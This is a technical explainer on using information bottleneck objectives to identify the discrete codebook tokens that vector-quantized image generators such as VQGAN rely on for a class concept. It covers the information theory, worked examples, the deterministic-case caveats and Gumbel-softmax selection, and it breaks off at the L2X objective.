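# Information bottleneck methods for finding the discrete tokens an image generator relies on

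## What are an image generator's discrete tokens, and what does relying on them mean?

A vector-quantized image generator first writes a picture as a small grid of whole numbers, then converts the grid into pixels. Each number points to one vector in a fixed list, the codebook, which the system learned earlier from real images. The numbers work roughly like words in a language model, and the same kind of neural network, the transformer, can predict both. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the learned codebook in a system called VQ-VAE. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) combined a transformer with a version of VQ-VAE that produces sharper images to make VQGAN.

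Because the grid is short and its entries come from a finite list, we can ask which entries matter for a given concept, such as "goldfinch". Asking the same question about pixels would be hopeless. An information bottleneck is one way to choose the entries. It rewards a selection for keeping information about the concept and penalizes it for keeping anything else. Judging such a selection first requires defining "token" and "relies".

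### From a label to a picture

*Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the selection method CORTEX, divides these generators into a codebook, a predictor and a decoder. The largest class-conditional VQGAN, for example, has a codebook of 16,384 vectors of 256 numbers each. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, 1,000 of them in the version researchers usually use.

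Suppose a user asks for class 11, goldfinch. The label goes into the predictor, a transformer with 48 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, as the first element of a sequence of 257. The other 256 elements are the picture. For the top left position the predictor computes a probability for every entry in the codebook, and a random draw settles which entry goes there. It then does the same for the next position to the right, now with the label and the first choice as input, and carries on row by row until a grid of 16 by 16 is full. Written out, with $c$ for the label and $s_i$ for the index at position $i$:

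$$p(s \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{256} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, c)$$

The system then replaces each index with its codebook vector, which gives a 16 × 16 × 256 block of numbers. The decoder, a mostly convolutional network, doubles the block's height and width four times to produce a 256 × 256 pixel image. The decoder doesn't receive the class label, so the label can make the image look like a goldfinch only through the tokens. Generators that take text work in much the same way. *CLIP-GEN* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same codebook size and number of tokens (256), but gives the predictor a numerical summary of the prompt instead of the class label used in VQGAN.

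The codebook comes from an earlier round of training that involves a fourth network, the encoder. It turns a real photograph into a 16 by 16 array of vectors $\hat z_{ij}$, and these can take any value at all. Vector quantization is the step that forces each of them onto the nearest entry $z_k$ of the codebook:

$$s_{ij} = \arg\min_{k} \lVert \hat z_{ij} - z_k \rVert$$

A toy codebook might have three entries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). If the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3), the distances to them are about 0.85, 0.36 and 1.88, so the position gets the entry (1, 0) and the small remainder is lost. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder together until the decoded image resembles the photograph. Choosing the nearest entry has no usable gradient, so Esser and colleagues, like van den Oord and colleagues before them, copy the gradient from the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's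 output. After this training, the encoder is used to convert photographs into grids from which the predictor can learn, but not to generate a new goldfinch.

Each position nominally corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The boundaries between patches are not exact, because the encoder and decoder each contain an attention layer that mixes information from all positions.

A token's patch shows only roughly where the token acts. The token's value can reflect things elsewhere in the photograph, and changing it can alter pixels well outside the patch.

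### Codes and tokens

A code is one entry in the codebook, whatever image or position it appears in. A token is one occurrence of a code at one position in one image. If code 5,210 appears at eleven positions in one goldfinch picture and at three in another, those are fourteen tokens of one code. Much of the literature, including Yang and colleagues, uses "token" for both.

Removing a token affects one position in one picture, whereas removing a code affects every position where it occurs, in every picture the model makes. Two tokens with the same code enter the decoder as identical vectors, but they may contribute to quite different things because their neighbours differ.

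Many codes are never used as tokens. Esser and colleagues report that their model uses only 973 of its 16,384 codes. Shi, Luo and colleagues give nearly the same figure, 5.9%, in *Scalable Image Tokenization with Index Backpropagation Quantization*. They attribute the low usage to training, where each step updates only the codes that the encoder selected, so the rest drift further from the encoder's outputs. Their method, IBQ, updates every code at every step and uses 96% of a codebook of the same size.

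### Other ways of filling the grid

VQGAN fills in tokens row by row, which is called raster order. Esser and colleagues tried several alternatives, including spirals, and raster order gave the lowest prediction loss (4.767, against 5.015 for the worst order). IBQ, a recent generator, also uses raster order.

Masked generators don't produce tokens in a fixed order. *MaskGIT* (2022) starts with a blank grid, predicts every token at once, keeps some of the predictions and predicts the rest again, finishing in about eight rounds. *Muse* (2023) does this from text prompts, keeping the highest-confidence predictions each round, and fills 256 positions in 24 rounds.

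*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) introduced next-scale generation, in which the predictor produces a whole coarse map of tokens, then progressively finer maps. Each finer map holds corrections to the coarser ones, so a single spot in the picture depends on several tokens, one from each scale. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies two current next-scale generators, Infinity for images and InfinityStar for video.

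One-dimensional generators arrange tokens in a sequence instead of a grid. TiTok, an early one, compresses an image into as few as 32 tokens that have no fixed place in the picture. Part of the appeal is saving computation, since a grid needs more tokens as resolution grows (*VibeToken*, 2026). The layout does not determine the order in which tokens are generated. For example, *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) fills a one-dimensional sequence by masked prediction. Some recent designs have no codebook. The tokens in *CaTok* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) are continuous vectors, so there are no codes to select.

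### Three meanings of "relies on"

A claim that a generator relies on a token for "goldfinch" can mean at least three things, and they call for different tests.

Saying that a generator relies on a token for a concept can mean that the token carries information about the concept. For example, seeing the token helps someone guess whether the picture shows a goldfinch. This is a statistical fact about a collection of images, and it doesn't show how the token affects the image. If the generator usually puts goldfinches among thistles, a thistle token is good evidence of a goldfinch, even if replacing the token would not change the bird. A classifier that predicts concepts from tokens, such as the one in CORTEX, provides this kind of evidence.

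Relying on a token can also mean that the decoder's pixels change when the token changes. The test is to swap that token, keep the other 255 fixed and decode again. Nearly every token should pass to some degree, because even a sky token affects the sky. The test is informative about goldfinches only if it measures whether the bird's pixels have changed.

Relying on a token can also mean that later tokens change when it changes. Testing this requires swapping the token while the predictor is still generating the sequence. *Progressive Checkerboards for Autoregressive Multiscale Image Generation* (2026) describes how the model samples each token from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it. In raster order, the top left token can therefore influence 255 others, while the bottom right token can influence none, even if it covers the bird's beak. Because sampling is random, two runs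 will differ even without a swap. A fair test compares the predictor's probabilities or uses the same random numbers in both runs.

The reach of this last kind of influence depends on the generator. In a masked generator, tokens that the model fixes in the same round cannot affect one another. *Muse* justifies fixing them together by assuming that many tokens are conditionally independent given the rest. In a next-scale generator, tokens in coarser maps influence those in finer maps, but tokens within the same map do not influence one another.

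A token's effect on the predictor may also differ from its effect on the final image. *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026) reports that the loss on predicting discrete tokens does not determine how good the decoded images are. This finding is about image quality, not concepts, but it gives some reason not to use the first effect as a stand-in for the second.

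### Counting the information

Information theory gives "carries information" an exact sense. The entropy of a variable $Y$ measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

With $n$ equally likely values this comes to $\log_2 n$. Naming one of 1,000 equally likely ImageNet classes therefore takes 9.97 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. For tokens $S$ and a concept $Y$:

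$$I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same values:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects $q$ when the values really follow $p$. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same, and swapping them generally changes the result. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the updated beliefs about the concept, after seeing the token's value, from the original beliefs, averaged over the token's values.

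If a black-and-yellow wing token narrows the 1,000 classes to ten equally likely birds, the remaining uncertainty is 3.32 bits. The token therefore supplied 6.64 bits, which is also the KL divergence between the class probabilities before and after seeing it. The amount of information depends on the alternatives and how likely they are. If the only question is "goldfinch or not?", the answer provides about 0.011 bits on average when one image in 1,000 is a goldfinch, and one bit when half are.

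The tokens can hold far more information than the image's class label. Van den Oord and colleagues note that the KL divergence of a definite choice among $K$ codes from a uniform distribution is $\log K$, which is 9 bits per token for their codebook of 512. VQGAN's 16,384 codes allow at most 14 bits per token, so 256 tokens can hold at most 3,584 bits, about 360 times what it takes to name the class.

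The real amount is lower. With 973 codes in use, the maximum falls to about 9.93 bits a token and 2,541 bits an image. 973 codes are also slightly too few for one token to label all 1,000 classes. Neighbouring tokens are partly predictable from each other, which lowers the amount further. Neither reduction closes the gap, since 2,541 bits is still about 255 times the 9.97 bits needed to specify a class.

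This gap is why a small set of tokens might be enough to preserve the concept. Most of the capacity has to encode other things, such as the bird's pose, the perch, the light and the blurred background. But the arithmetic shows only that a small set could be enough. The information could still be spread so that no small set contains it. For example, if the class were the sum of all 256 code numbers, modulo 1,000, and the codes were otherwise random, 255 of the tokens would reveal almost nothing about the class. Real images are unlikely to be like this, since a goldfinch's wing, head and beak can each identify it, but only experiments can confirm that.

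Ten bits are enough to identify the bird as a goldfinch, but too few to also specify which way it faces, what it is sitting on and how every feather looks. Preserving the picture itself, with all of those details, would require keeping most of the tokens in the grid.

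## What does an information bottleneck objective ask of a set of tokens?

Because an information bottleneck measures both its reward and its penalty in bits, it can give any selection of tokens a single score.

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed the idea to fix a problem in lossy compression. The existing theory judged a compressed signal by its distance from the original, called distortion, but somebody had to choose the distance measure, and nobody knows the right one for speech. The paper adds another variable that determines what counts as relevant, such as a transcript of the words. A good summary of the sound is then a short one that still predicts the transcript.

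Write $X$ for the token grid, $Z$ for the part we keep and $Y$ for the target, for now the concept. The objective is to choose $Z$ to maximize

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

$I(Z;Y)$ is the number of bits that the kept tokens supply about the concept. It can't exceed $I(X;Y)$, the amount in the whole grid.

$I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits of information the kept tokens give about the grid. If we keep some tokens exactly and blank out the rest, it equals the joint entropy of the kept tokens. Keeping a position that holds the same sky code in every picture therefore adds nothing to $I(X;Z)$. Keeping a patch of feathers that could hold any of 973 codes adds up to 9.93 bits.

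The weight $\beta$ sets how much the objective penalizes each bit. At $\beta = 0.2$, a token that adds five bits to the penalized term improves the objective only if it also adds more than one bit about the concept.

Papers differ in where they put $\beta$. Tishby and colleagues minimize $I(X;Z) - \beta I(Z;Y)$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps more information. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) moved $\beta$ to the $I(X;Z)$ term, as *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) points out. A $\beta$ of 0.2 in the formula above corresponds to a $\beta$ of 5 in Tishby and colleagues' formula.

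$Z$ must be computed from $X$ alone, without using $Y$. Otherwise we could write "goldfinch" on a blank grid and get a perfect score. This condition implies that $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Z)$, so the kept tokens can't contain more information about the bird than about the picture. When $\beta$ is above 1, every informative selection therefore has a negative score, and the best choice is to keep nothing.

### Choosing the target

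The target could be the concept or the generator's output, and the objective behaves very differently in the two cases.

Suppose $Y$ is the exact finished image. The decoder is deterministic, so the grid determines the image. If no two grids decode to exactly the same pixels, the image also determines the grid, and $I(Z;Y)$ equals $I(X;Z)$ for every $Z$. The score becomes $(1-\beta)\,I(X;Z)$. Maximizing it keeps all the information in the grid when $\beta$ is below 1 and none when $\beta$ is above 1, so the exact image is useless as a target for selecting tokens. The target needs to be coarser than the pixels, such as the class that an image classifier assigns to the decoded image.

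Yang and colleagues take the concept $Y$ to be the ImageNet class they gave VQGAN to generate the image. This concept is already coarse, since the class carries at most 9.97 bits. The label comes before the tokens in this setup, but the condition on $Z$ still holds because it only requires that the selection use the tokens and not the label.

Tishby and colleagues derived equations for the optimal $Z$, which groups inputs that predict the target in similar ways rather than selecting tokens. For goldfinches, it would put every grid that clearly shows a goldfinch into one group and discard the rest of the picture, so $Z$ would amount to a classifier's output. To learn which parts of the grid matter, we have to require that $Z$ consist of tokens from the grid, with the other positions blank.

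Their equations also need the probability of every input. That is manageable for a modest table of words and documents, but 973 codes and 256 positions give about $2^{2541}$ possible grids, which is too many to list.

### Two bounds that make the score computable

Alemi and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing both terms with quantities that a neural network can estimate from samples. They replaced the credit with a lower bound and the penalty with an upper bound, so the computed score never exceeds the true one.

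**The credit.** The difficulty in $I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$ is the last term, because it depends on the true probability $p(y \mid z)$ of each concept given the kept tokens. We don't know that probability, but we can train an extractor to guess it. Call its guess $q(y \mid z)$. Its cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a classifier, is its average surprise at the right answer:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y \mid Z)\right] = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\, D\big(p(y \mid Z)\,\|\,q(y \mid Z)\big)$$

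The KL divergence at the end can't be negative, so the cross-entropy is at least $H(Y \mid Z)$, and

$$I(Z;Y) \ge H(Y) - \mathrm{CE}$$

The gap between the bound and the true information equals the error in the extractor's predicted probabilities, averaged over its inputs. Any extractor gives a valid bound, but a poor one may give a useless bound, and accuracy alone doesn't show how tight the bound is. Take a yes-or-no concept that is true half the time and a token that agrees with it 80% of the time. An extractor that answers with 80% confidence has a cross-entropy of 0.722 bits, which gives the correct figure of 0.278 bits. An extractor that gives the same answers with 99% confidence is right just as often, but its cross-entropy is 1.340 bits and the bound drops to −0.340 bits.

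Accuracy does imply a weaker bound, through Fano's inequality. The best extractor that Yang and colleagues trained names the right class for 53.07% of generated images. If the classes are equally common, an error rate of 46.93% leaves at most 5.67 bits of uncertainty about the class on average, so the tokens carry at least 4.29 of the 9.97 bits. The other 5.67 bits could be missing from the tokens, or present in a form that this extractor can't read. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the shortfall comes from VQGAN, which doesn't always generate an image of the class it was given.

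The bound also holds only if we measure the cross-entropy on new images. An extractor can memorize its training set, and the training loss then makes the tokens seem more informative than they are. When Alemi and colleagues relaxed the bottleneck on handwritten digits, the measured information about the digit kept rising on the training images but not necessarily on the test images.

**The cost.** Written as an average KL divergence, the cost compares the distribution of $Z$ for one particular grid with its distribution over all grids:

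$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}_X\, D\big(p(z \mid X)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

We choose the selection rule, so we know $p(z \mid x)$. We don't know $p(z)$, since it is an average over all those grids. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed reference distribution $r(z)$ in its place:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\, D\big(p(z \mid X)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = I(X;Z) + D\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \ge I(X;Z)$$

The original paper by Tishby and colleagues includes a lemma showing that the true $p(z)$ minimizes this average, so a wrong reference can only increase it.

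For example, if a position holds one of two codes, each half the time, keeping that position reveals one bit. If the reference assigns the codes probabilities of 90% and 10%, the information term is 1.737 bits, of which 0.737 comes from the mismatch between the reference and the codes' actual frequencies.

The penalty on each token depends on the reference distribution. If the reference treats all the codes in VQGAN's codebook as equally likely, every kept token adds the full 14 bits, whether it is plain sky or a rare feather pattern, so penalizing information is the same as penalizing the number of tokens kept. If the reference follows the real frequency of each code, common codes add fewer bits than rare ones.

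An information estimate of zero is reliable because the estimate can err only by being too high. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, rely on this when they explain image classifiers by adding noise to activations. If the estimate for a region is zero, the classifier can reach its decision without information from that region. They note that the classifier might still use the region without the noise. Similarly, an image generator might normally use tokens that a selection leaves out.

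Putting the two bounds together gives a loss to minimize:

$$\mathrm{CE} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_X\, D\big(p(z \mid X)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

Alemi and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a $Z$ made of 256 noisy numbers. It cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best results came with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01, where the measured information was between about 10 and 100 bits, although naming one of ten digits takes only 3.32 bits. When they raised $\beta$ past about 0.01, the information fell below 3.32 bits and the error rate rose sharply. So a network can do well while its measured information is several times what is needed to name the label, and we shouldn't expect to measure ten bits for a goldfinch either.

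### A version for discrete tokens

Alemi and colleagues worked with continuous numbers, where an exact copy can carry infinitely many bits, so some noise is needed to make the information penalty meaningful. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, gives this as the reason for adding noise to the signals that pass between image patches in a vision transformer. Tokens don't have this problem, because each comes from a finite list and even an exact copy carries a finite number of bits.

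The version below is derived here from the two bounds. Its closest published relative seems to be the distributed information bottleneck in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022), which puts a separate bottleneck on each input feature. Murphy also sums a separate cost for each of the 36 attention heads in a small transformer, under a single $\beta$.

Random masking keeps the token at position $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ and otherwise replaces it with a mask symbol that isn't in the codebook, so the result shows which positions are blank. These choices are independent of each other and of the image. Setting every $\lambda_i$ to 0 or 1 gives an ordinary set of tokens, and allowing values in between gives a continuous version that a computer can adjust in small steps.

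Let $S$ be the set of positions that happen to survive and $X_S$ the tokens there. The pattern of blanks carries no information about the image, because we drew it without looking. All the information is in the surviving tokens:

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_S P(S)\, H(X_S)$$

The joint entropy of several tokens is at most the sum of their separate entropies. Position $i$ survives with probability $\lambda_i$, so

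$$I(X;Z) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, H(X_i)$$

The two sides are equal when the tokens are independent. This is the KL bound again, with a reference distribution that masks position $i$ with probability $1-\lambda_i$ and otherwise draws a code at its usual frequency for that position. The full objective, leaving out the constant $H(Y)$, is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y \mid Z)\right] - \beta \sum_i \lambda_i\, H(X_i)$$

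Real tokens aren't independent, so the sum overestimates the information they reveal together. If two neighbouring sky positions always hold the same code, and that code has an entropy of 3 bits, keeping both reveals 3 bits, but the sum is 6 bits.

The formula is accurate only if the mask is visible. Suppose we keep a fair coin flip with probability 0.5. If a mask appears whenever we drop the flip, the result carries half a bit about it. If we replace the dropped flip with a fresh one, nobody can tell which values are original, and the result carries only 0.19 bits. The formula would still give an upper bound, but a loose one.

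The extractor also has to be trained on masked grids. If it is trained only on complete grids, it may make erratic predictions when most positions are masked, which makes the tokens look less informative than they are.

The assumption that we choose positions without looking at the image is more of a problem. To explain a particular picture of a bird, we want to keep the tokens on the bird, wherever it is. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes one such method, VIBI, which trains an explainer to select pieces of each input separately. But once the choice depends on the image, the pattern of blanks can carry information too. There are about $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose 10 positions out of 256, enough to encode up to 58 bits, nearly six times what is needed to identify an ImageNet class. In principle, a selector could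 mark goldfinches by keeping the top row and tench by keeping the bottom one, and an extractor trained alongside it would learn to identify the class from the positions alone. The sum of $\lambda_i H(X_i)$ doesn't include the information carried by the positions.

### A four-token example

Suppose the concept $Y$ is "goldfinch or not" and each answer is true half the time, so $H(Y)$ is one bit. The grid has four tokens, and each takes one of two codes equally often.

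Tokens $t_1$ and $t_2$, which might come from the bird's wing and head, both match the concept perfectly. Token $t_3$, which might come from a thistle that often appears with the bird, matches it 80% of the time and so carries 0.278 bits of information about the concept. Token $t_4$ is a coin flip unrelated to the bird. Each token has an entropy of one bit, so each adds one bit to the summed penalty. The table gives the scores at $\beta = 0.2$, both with this penalty and with one that uses the exact joint entropy.

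| Tokens kept | Bits about the concept | Summed entropy | Score with summed entropy | Score with joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $t_3$ | 0.278 | 1 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| $t_4$ | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| $t_1, t_2$ | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $t_1, t_3$ | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.656 |
| all four | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.456 |

The objective picks a single perfect token. It leaves out $t_4$, which is irrelevant, and $t_3$, which adds nothing once $t_1$ is included. The thistle has a small positive score on its own, so it would be worth keeping if the bird's tokens weren't available.

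The last column shows that, under the exact cost, keeping both $t_1$ and $t_2$ is as good as keeping one, because a copy reveals nothing new about the grid. The summed cost is less accurate because it counts the shared information twice, but this double counting makes the smaller set score better. We need it if we want few tokens and not just few bits.

Neither version distinguishes $t_1$ from $t_2$, because swapping them leaves every score unchanged. Which one a program returns therefore depends on its starting point or on chance. Someone who sees the wing selected and the head left out could easily conclude, wrongly, that the head doesn't matter. Keeping each token with the same probability doesn't help either, since the best summed score is then 0.64, at a probability of 0.8.

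For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the best choice is to keep $t_1$ alone. This scores $1 - \beta$, which is higher than the score of any larger set and higher than the $0.278 - \beta$ for $t_3$ alone. At $\beta = 1$, keeping $t_1$ scores zero, the same as keeping nothing, and above 1 the empty set is best. Keeping $t_1$ with probability $\lambda$ doesn't make this change gradual, because the score $\lambda(1-\beta)$ is highest at $\lambda = 1$ when $\beta < 1$ and at $\lambda = 0$ when $\beta > 1$.

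### Why changing the price may not trace the trade-off

People often run a bottleneck at many values of $\beta$ to get gradually smaller summaries as $\beta$ increases. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) showed in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that this fails whenever $Y$ is a function of $X$, meaning that the input fully determines the answer.

Let $F(r)$ be the most information about $Y$ that any summary can carry if it keeps at most $r$ bits about $X$. It can't be more than $r$, and it can't be more than $H(Y)$. When $X$ determines $Y$, a very simple summary reaches both limits: work out $Y$, report it with some probability, and otherwise report nothing. In the four-token example, this is the same as keeping $t_1$ some of the time. So

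$$F(r) = \min\big(r,\, H(Y)\big)$$

The graph of $F(r)$ rises with slope 1 until $r = H(Y)$ and is flat after that. With a penalty of $\beta$ per bit, the score is $F(r) - \beta r$. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, each bit up to $H(Y)$ raises the score by $1 - \beta$ and each bit after that lowers it by $\beta$, so the best choice is always the corner, $r = H(Y)$. At $\beta = 1$, every $r$ from 0 to $H(Y)$ gives the same score. Above 1, the best choice is $r = 0$.

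This hides solutions we might want to see. Suppose four species of bird are equally common, and two independent tokens identify them: one gives the colour and the other the beak shape, one bit each. Keeping both tokens scores $2 - 2\beta$, and keeping one scores $1 - \beta$. Keeping both is best when $\beta < 1$, and keeping neither is best when $\beta > 1$. No value of $\beta$ makes a single token the only best answer, although it is a sensible summary at half the size.

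Kolchinsky and colleagues' remedy is to square the cost:

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)^2$$

Each additional bit now adds a larger penalty than the one before. In the bird example, both tokens together score $2 - 4\beta$ and a single token scores $1 - \beta$. We get both tokens when $\beta$ is below one third, one token when it is between one third and 1, and none when it is above 1. In general, the squared score peaks at $r = 1/(2\beta)$ on the sloping part of the graph. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) proves that squaring is one of a family of penalties that work. It also gives the exact relation between $\beta$ and the number of bits, so a user who wants a particular size has to solve the problem only once. For instance, a $\beta$ of 0.1 in the squared version keeps 5 of the 9.97 bits in an ImageNet class.

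Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST by training a network with a two-number bottleneck. With the ordinary compression term, they found only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster for each of the ten digits, and complete collapse. The collapse came at a $\beta$ of about 0.45 instead of 1, which they attributed to practical details of the training. With the squared compression term, they got ten clusters at $\beta = 0.05$, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.0.

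But the intermediate solutions weren't meaningful. One three-cluster solution put 1 and 7 in clusters of their own and the other eight digits together, and other runs with the same $\beta$ grouped them differently. The objective measures only how many bits survive, so a summary that groups a collie with a teapot can score as well as one that groups it with a retriever. Stronger compression therefore needn't turn "goldfinch" into "finch" and then "bird". The four-token example has the same weakness. With the squared compression term and a $\beta$ of 1, the best gradual solution is to keep $t_1$ half the time, which gives a different point on the graph but no new information about the tokens.

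### How far the problem applies to token sets

The theorem allows $Z$ to be anything we can compute from the grid, including the label itself. A set of tokens is more restricted, and this can make the problem less severe. In the four-species example, suppose the beak token also records an irrelevant coin flip, such as whether the background is light or dark. It then carries two bits, only one of which is about the species. Under the ordinary objective, the best set is both tokens when $\beta$ is below 0.5, the colour token alone when $\beta$ is between 0.5 and 1, and no tokens when $\beta$ is above 1. Changing $\beta$ therefore gives sets of different sizes, even though the grid still determines the species. Real tokens routinely mix relevant and irrelevant detail, so trying a range of $\beta$ values will probably produce several different sets. It can still miss good ones, as it did when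 neither token carried irrelevant detail.

It also matters whether the grid fully determines the concept. If $Y$ is a fixed classifier's top choice for the decoded image, it does. If $Y$ is the label given to the generator, some images may be ambiguous. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that a little ambiguity has little effect. With 1,000 equally common classes, a best possible extractor that errs on 1% of images, and a $\beta$ of 0.5, their formula puts the amount of information kept within about 2.7 bits of the corner at 9.97 bits. Their proof applies only if the best possible error rate is at most 25%. The extractor in CORTEX errs on 47% of images, but a better one might err much less often, so that figure doesn't show whether the proof covers VQGAN's tokens.

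We can avoid the question by replacing the penalty on each bit with a limit on the number of bits. Kolchinsky and colleagues define the trade-off this way, as finding the $Z$ with the most information about $Y$ among those that keep at most $r$ bits. This reaches every point on the graph, including those that no value of $\beta$ reaches. They note that standard optimization software has difficulty handling a limit on mutual information. A limit on the number of tokens is much easier to state and check, but a limit of ten still leaves the $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ possible sets for a single grid, far too many to try one by one.

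## How can a small token set be found in practice?

A grid of 256 tokens contains about $2.8 \times 10^{29}$ different sets of 20. Scoring all of them for a single image would take about nine trillion years at a billion sets per second.

The easiest shortcut is a greedy search, which starts with the single most informative token and repeatedly adds whichever token helps most. Reaching 20 tokens this way takes only 4,930 trials. But a greedy search can miss tokens that are informative only together. Suppose two positions each hold one of two codes at random, and the picture shows a goldfinch exactly when the codes match. The two tokens together give the full bit of information about whether the bird is there, but neither gives any alone, so neither appears worth adding first.

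Better shortcuts exist, but none can work well on every problem unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves this for small sets that preserve a classifier's decision. It calls a set of inputs $\delta$-relevant if fixing them and randomizing the rest leaves the decision unchanged with probability at least $\delta$. For any $\delta$ in $[1/2, 1)$, deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of a given size exists is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete. The problem is hard because there are many candidate sets (the NP part) and because checking even one exactly requires counting over all the ways to fill in the other inputs (the PP part).

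Sampling makes checking a candidate set manageable, since about 400 random fill-ins estimate the probability to within five percentage points. Searching for a small set is still hard. Even in a simplified case where sampling can settle each check, approximating the size of the smallest set to within any reasonable factor is NP-hard.

These are worst-case results, and a real goldfinch may be much easier. But they rule out a general guarantee. When a program returns 20 tokens, we can test whether those 20 preserve the decision, but we usually can't tell whether 5 would have been enough.

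### Keeping tokens partway

Most practical methods replace the yes-or-no choice at each position with a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, so that a computer can improve the whole selection in small steps. One version is

$$\min_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big)\big] + \mu \sum_i m_i, \qquad \tilde x_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\, n_i$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is the input at position $i$, $n_i$ is a random replacement and $d$ measures how far the output moves. The weight $\mu$ is the penalty for keeping a position. This is a rate-distortion problem, where the rate is how much of the input we keep and the distortion is how far the output moves.

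Schulz and colleagues solve a similar problem for one photograph at a time. Their masks start at 0.993 everywhere, which lets nearly all the information through. Ten gradient steps then lower the masks where the classifier doesn't need the information. Each step uses ten copies of the photograph with different noise, making 100 runs in total. Afterwards the classifier usually gives the target class a probability close to 1. Their penalty measures information in bits. They contrast it with a rate-distortion method by Macdonald and co-workers (2019), which minimizes the norm of the mask, and this is closer to counting positions.

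Partial masks are awkward for discrete tokens because they can produce vectors outside the codebook. In the toy codebook from earlier, with entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), a token halfway between the last two is (0.5, 1), which is equally far from all three entries. If a decoder was trained only on codebook vectors, its output for this vector may reveal little about the effect of fully keeping or replacing the token.

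### The Gumbel-softmax

The Gumbel-softmax keeps the choice discrete, or nearly discrete, and still provides a gradient. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three codes, A, B and C, and we want to draw one.

The procedure draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each code, converts it into noise, $G_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, and adds the noise to the code's log-probability. Choosing the code with the largest sum samples exactly from the original probabilities, so over many draws A is chosen half the time, B 30% and C 20%. If $u$ is 0.3 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C, B is chosen.

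Taking the largest sum has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in the probabilities almost never changes the winner. So the procedure applies a softmax to the sums at a temperature $\tau$:

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ln p_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln p_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

| Code | Log-probability | Noise | Sum | Share at $\tau = 1$ | Share at $\tau = 0.5$ | Share at $\tau = 0.1$ |
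|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| B | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| C | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In the straight-through version, the rest of the network receives the hard choice (0, 1, 0), so it processes only real codes. In the backward pass, training uses the gradient of the soft shares instead. Suppose more of code A, which the draw didn't choose, would lower the loss, with a gradient of −1 on A's share and zero on the others. At $\tau = 1$, the update still raises A's log-probability by 0.16 and lowers B's by 0.13 and C's by 0.03, each multiplied by the learning rate.

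This gradient is biased because it comes from a slightly different function than the one the network computed. Lowering the temperature brings the two functions closer but makes training erratic. In this draw, the slope of B's share with respect to its own log-probability is 0.23 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.00008 at $\tau = 0.1$. Most draws at the lower temperature give a slope near zero, while a near-tie gives a slope of 2.5.

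To choose positions instead of codes, we replace the three codes with the 256 positions of the grid.

### L2X: a fixed number of features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used the Gumbel-softmax to train a selector called L2X. Its user fixes a number $k$, and the selector looks at each input and keeps $k$ of its features, such as words or image patches. The objective is

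$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\; I(X_S; Y) \quad \text{with } S \sim \mathcal{E}(X),\; |S| = k$$

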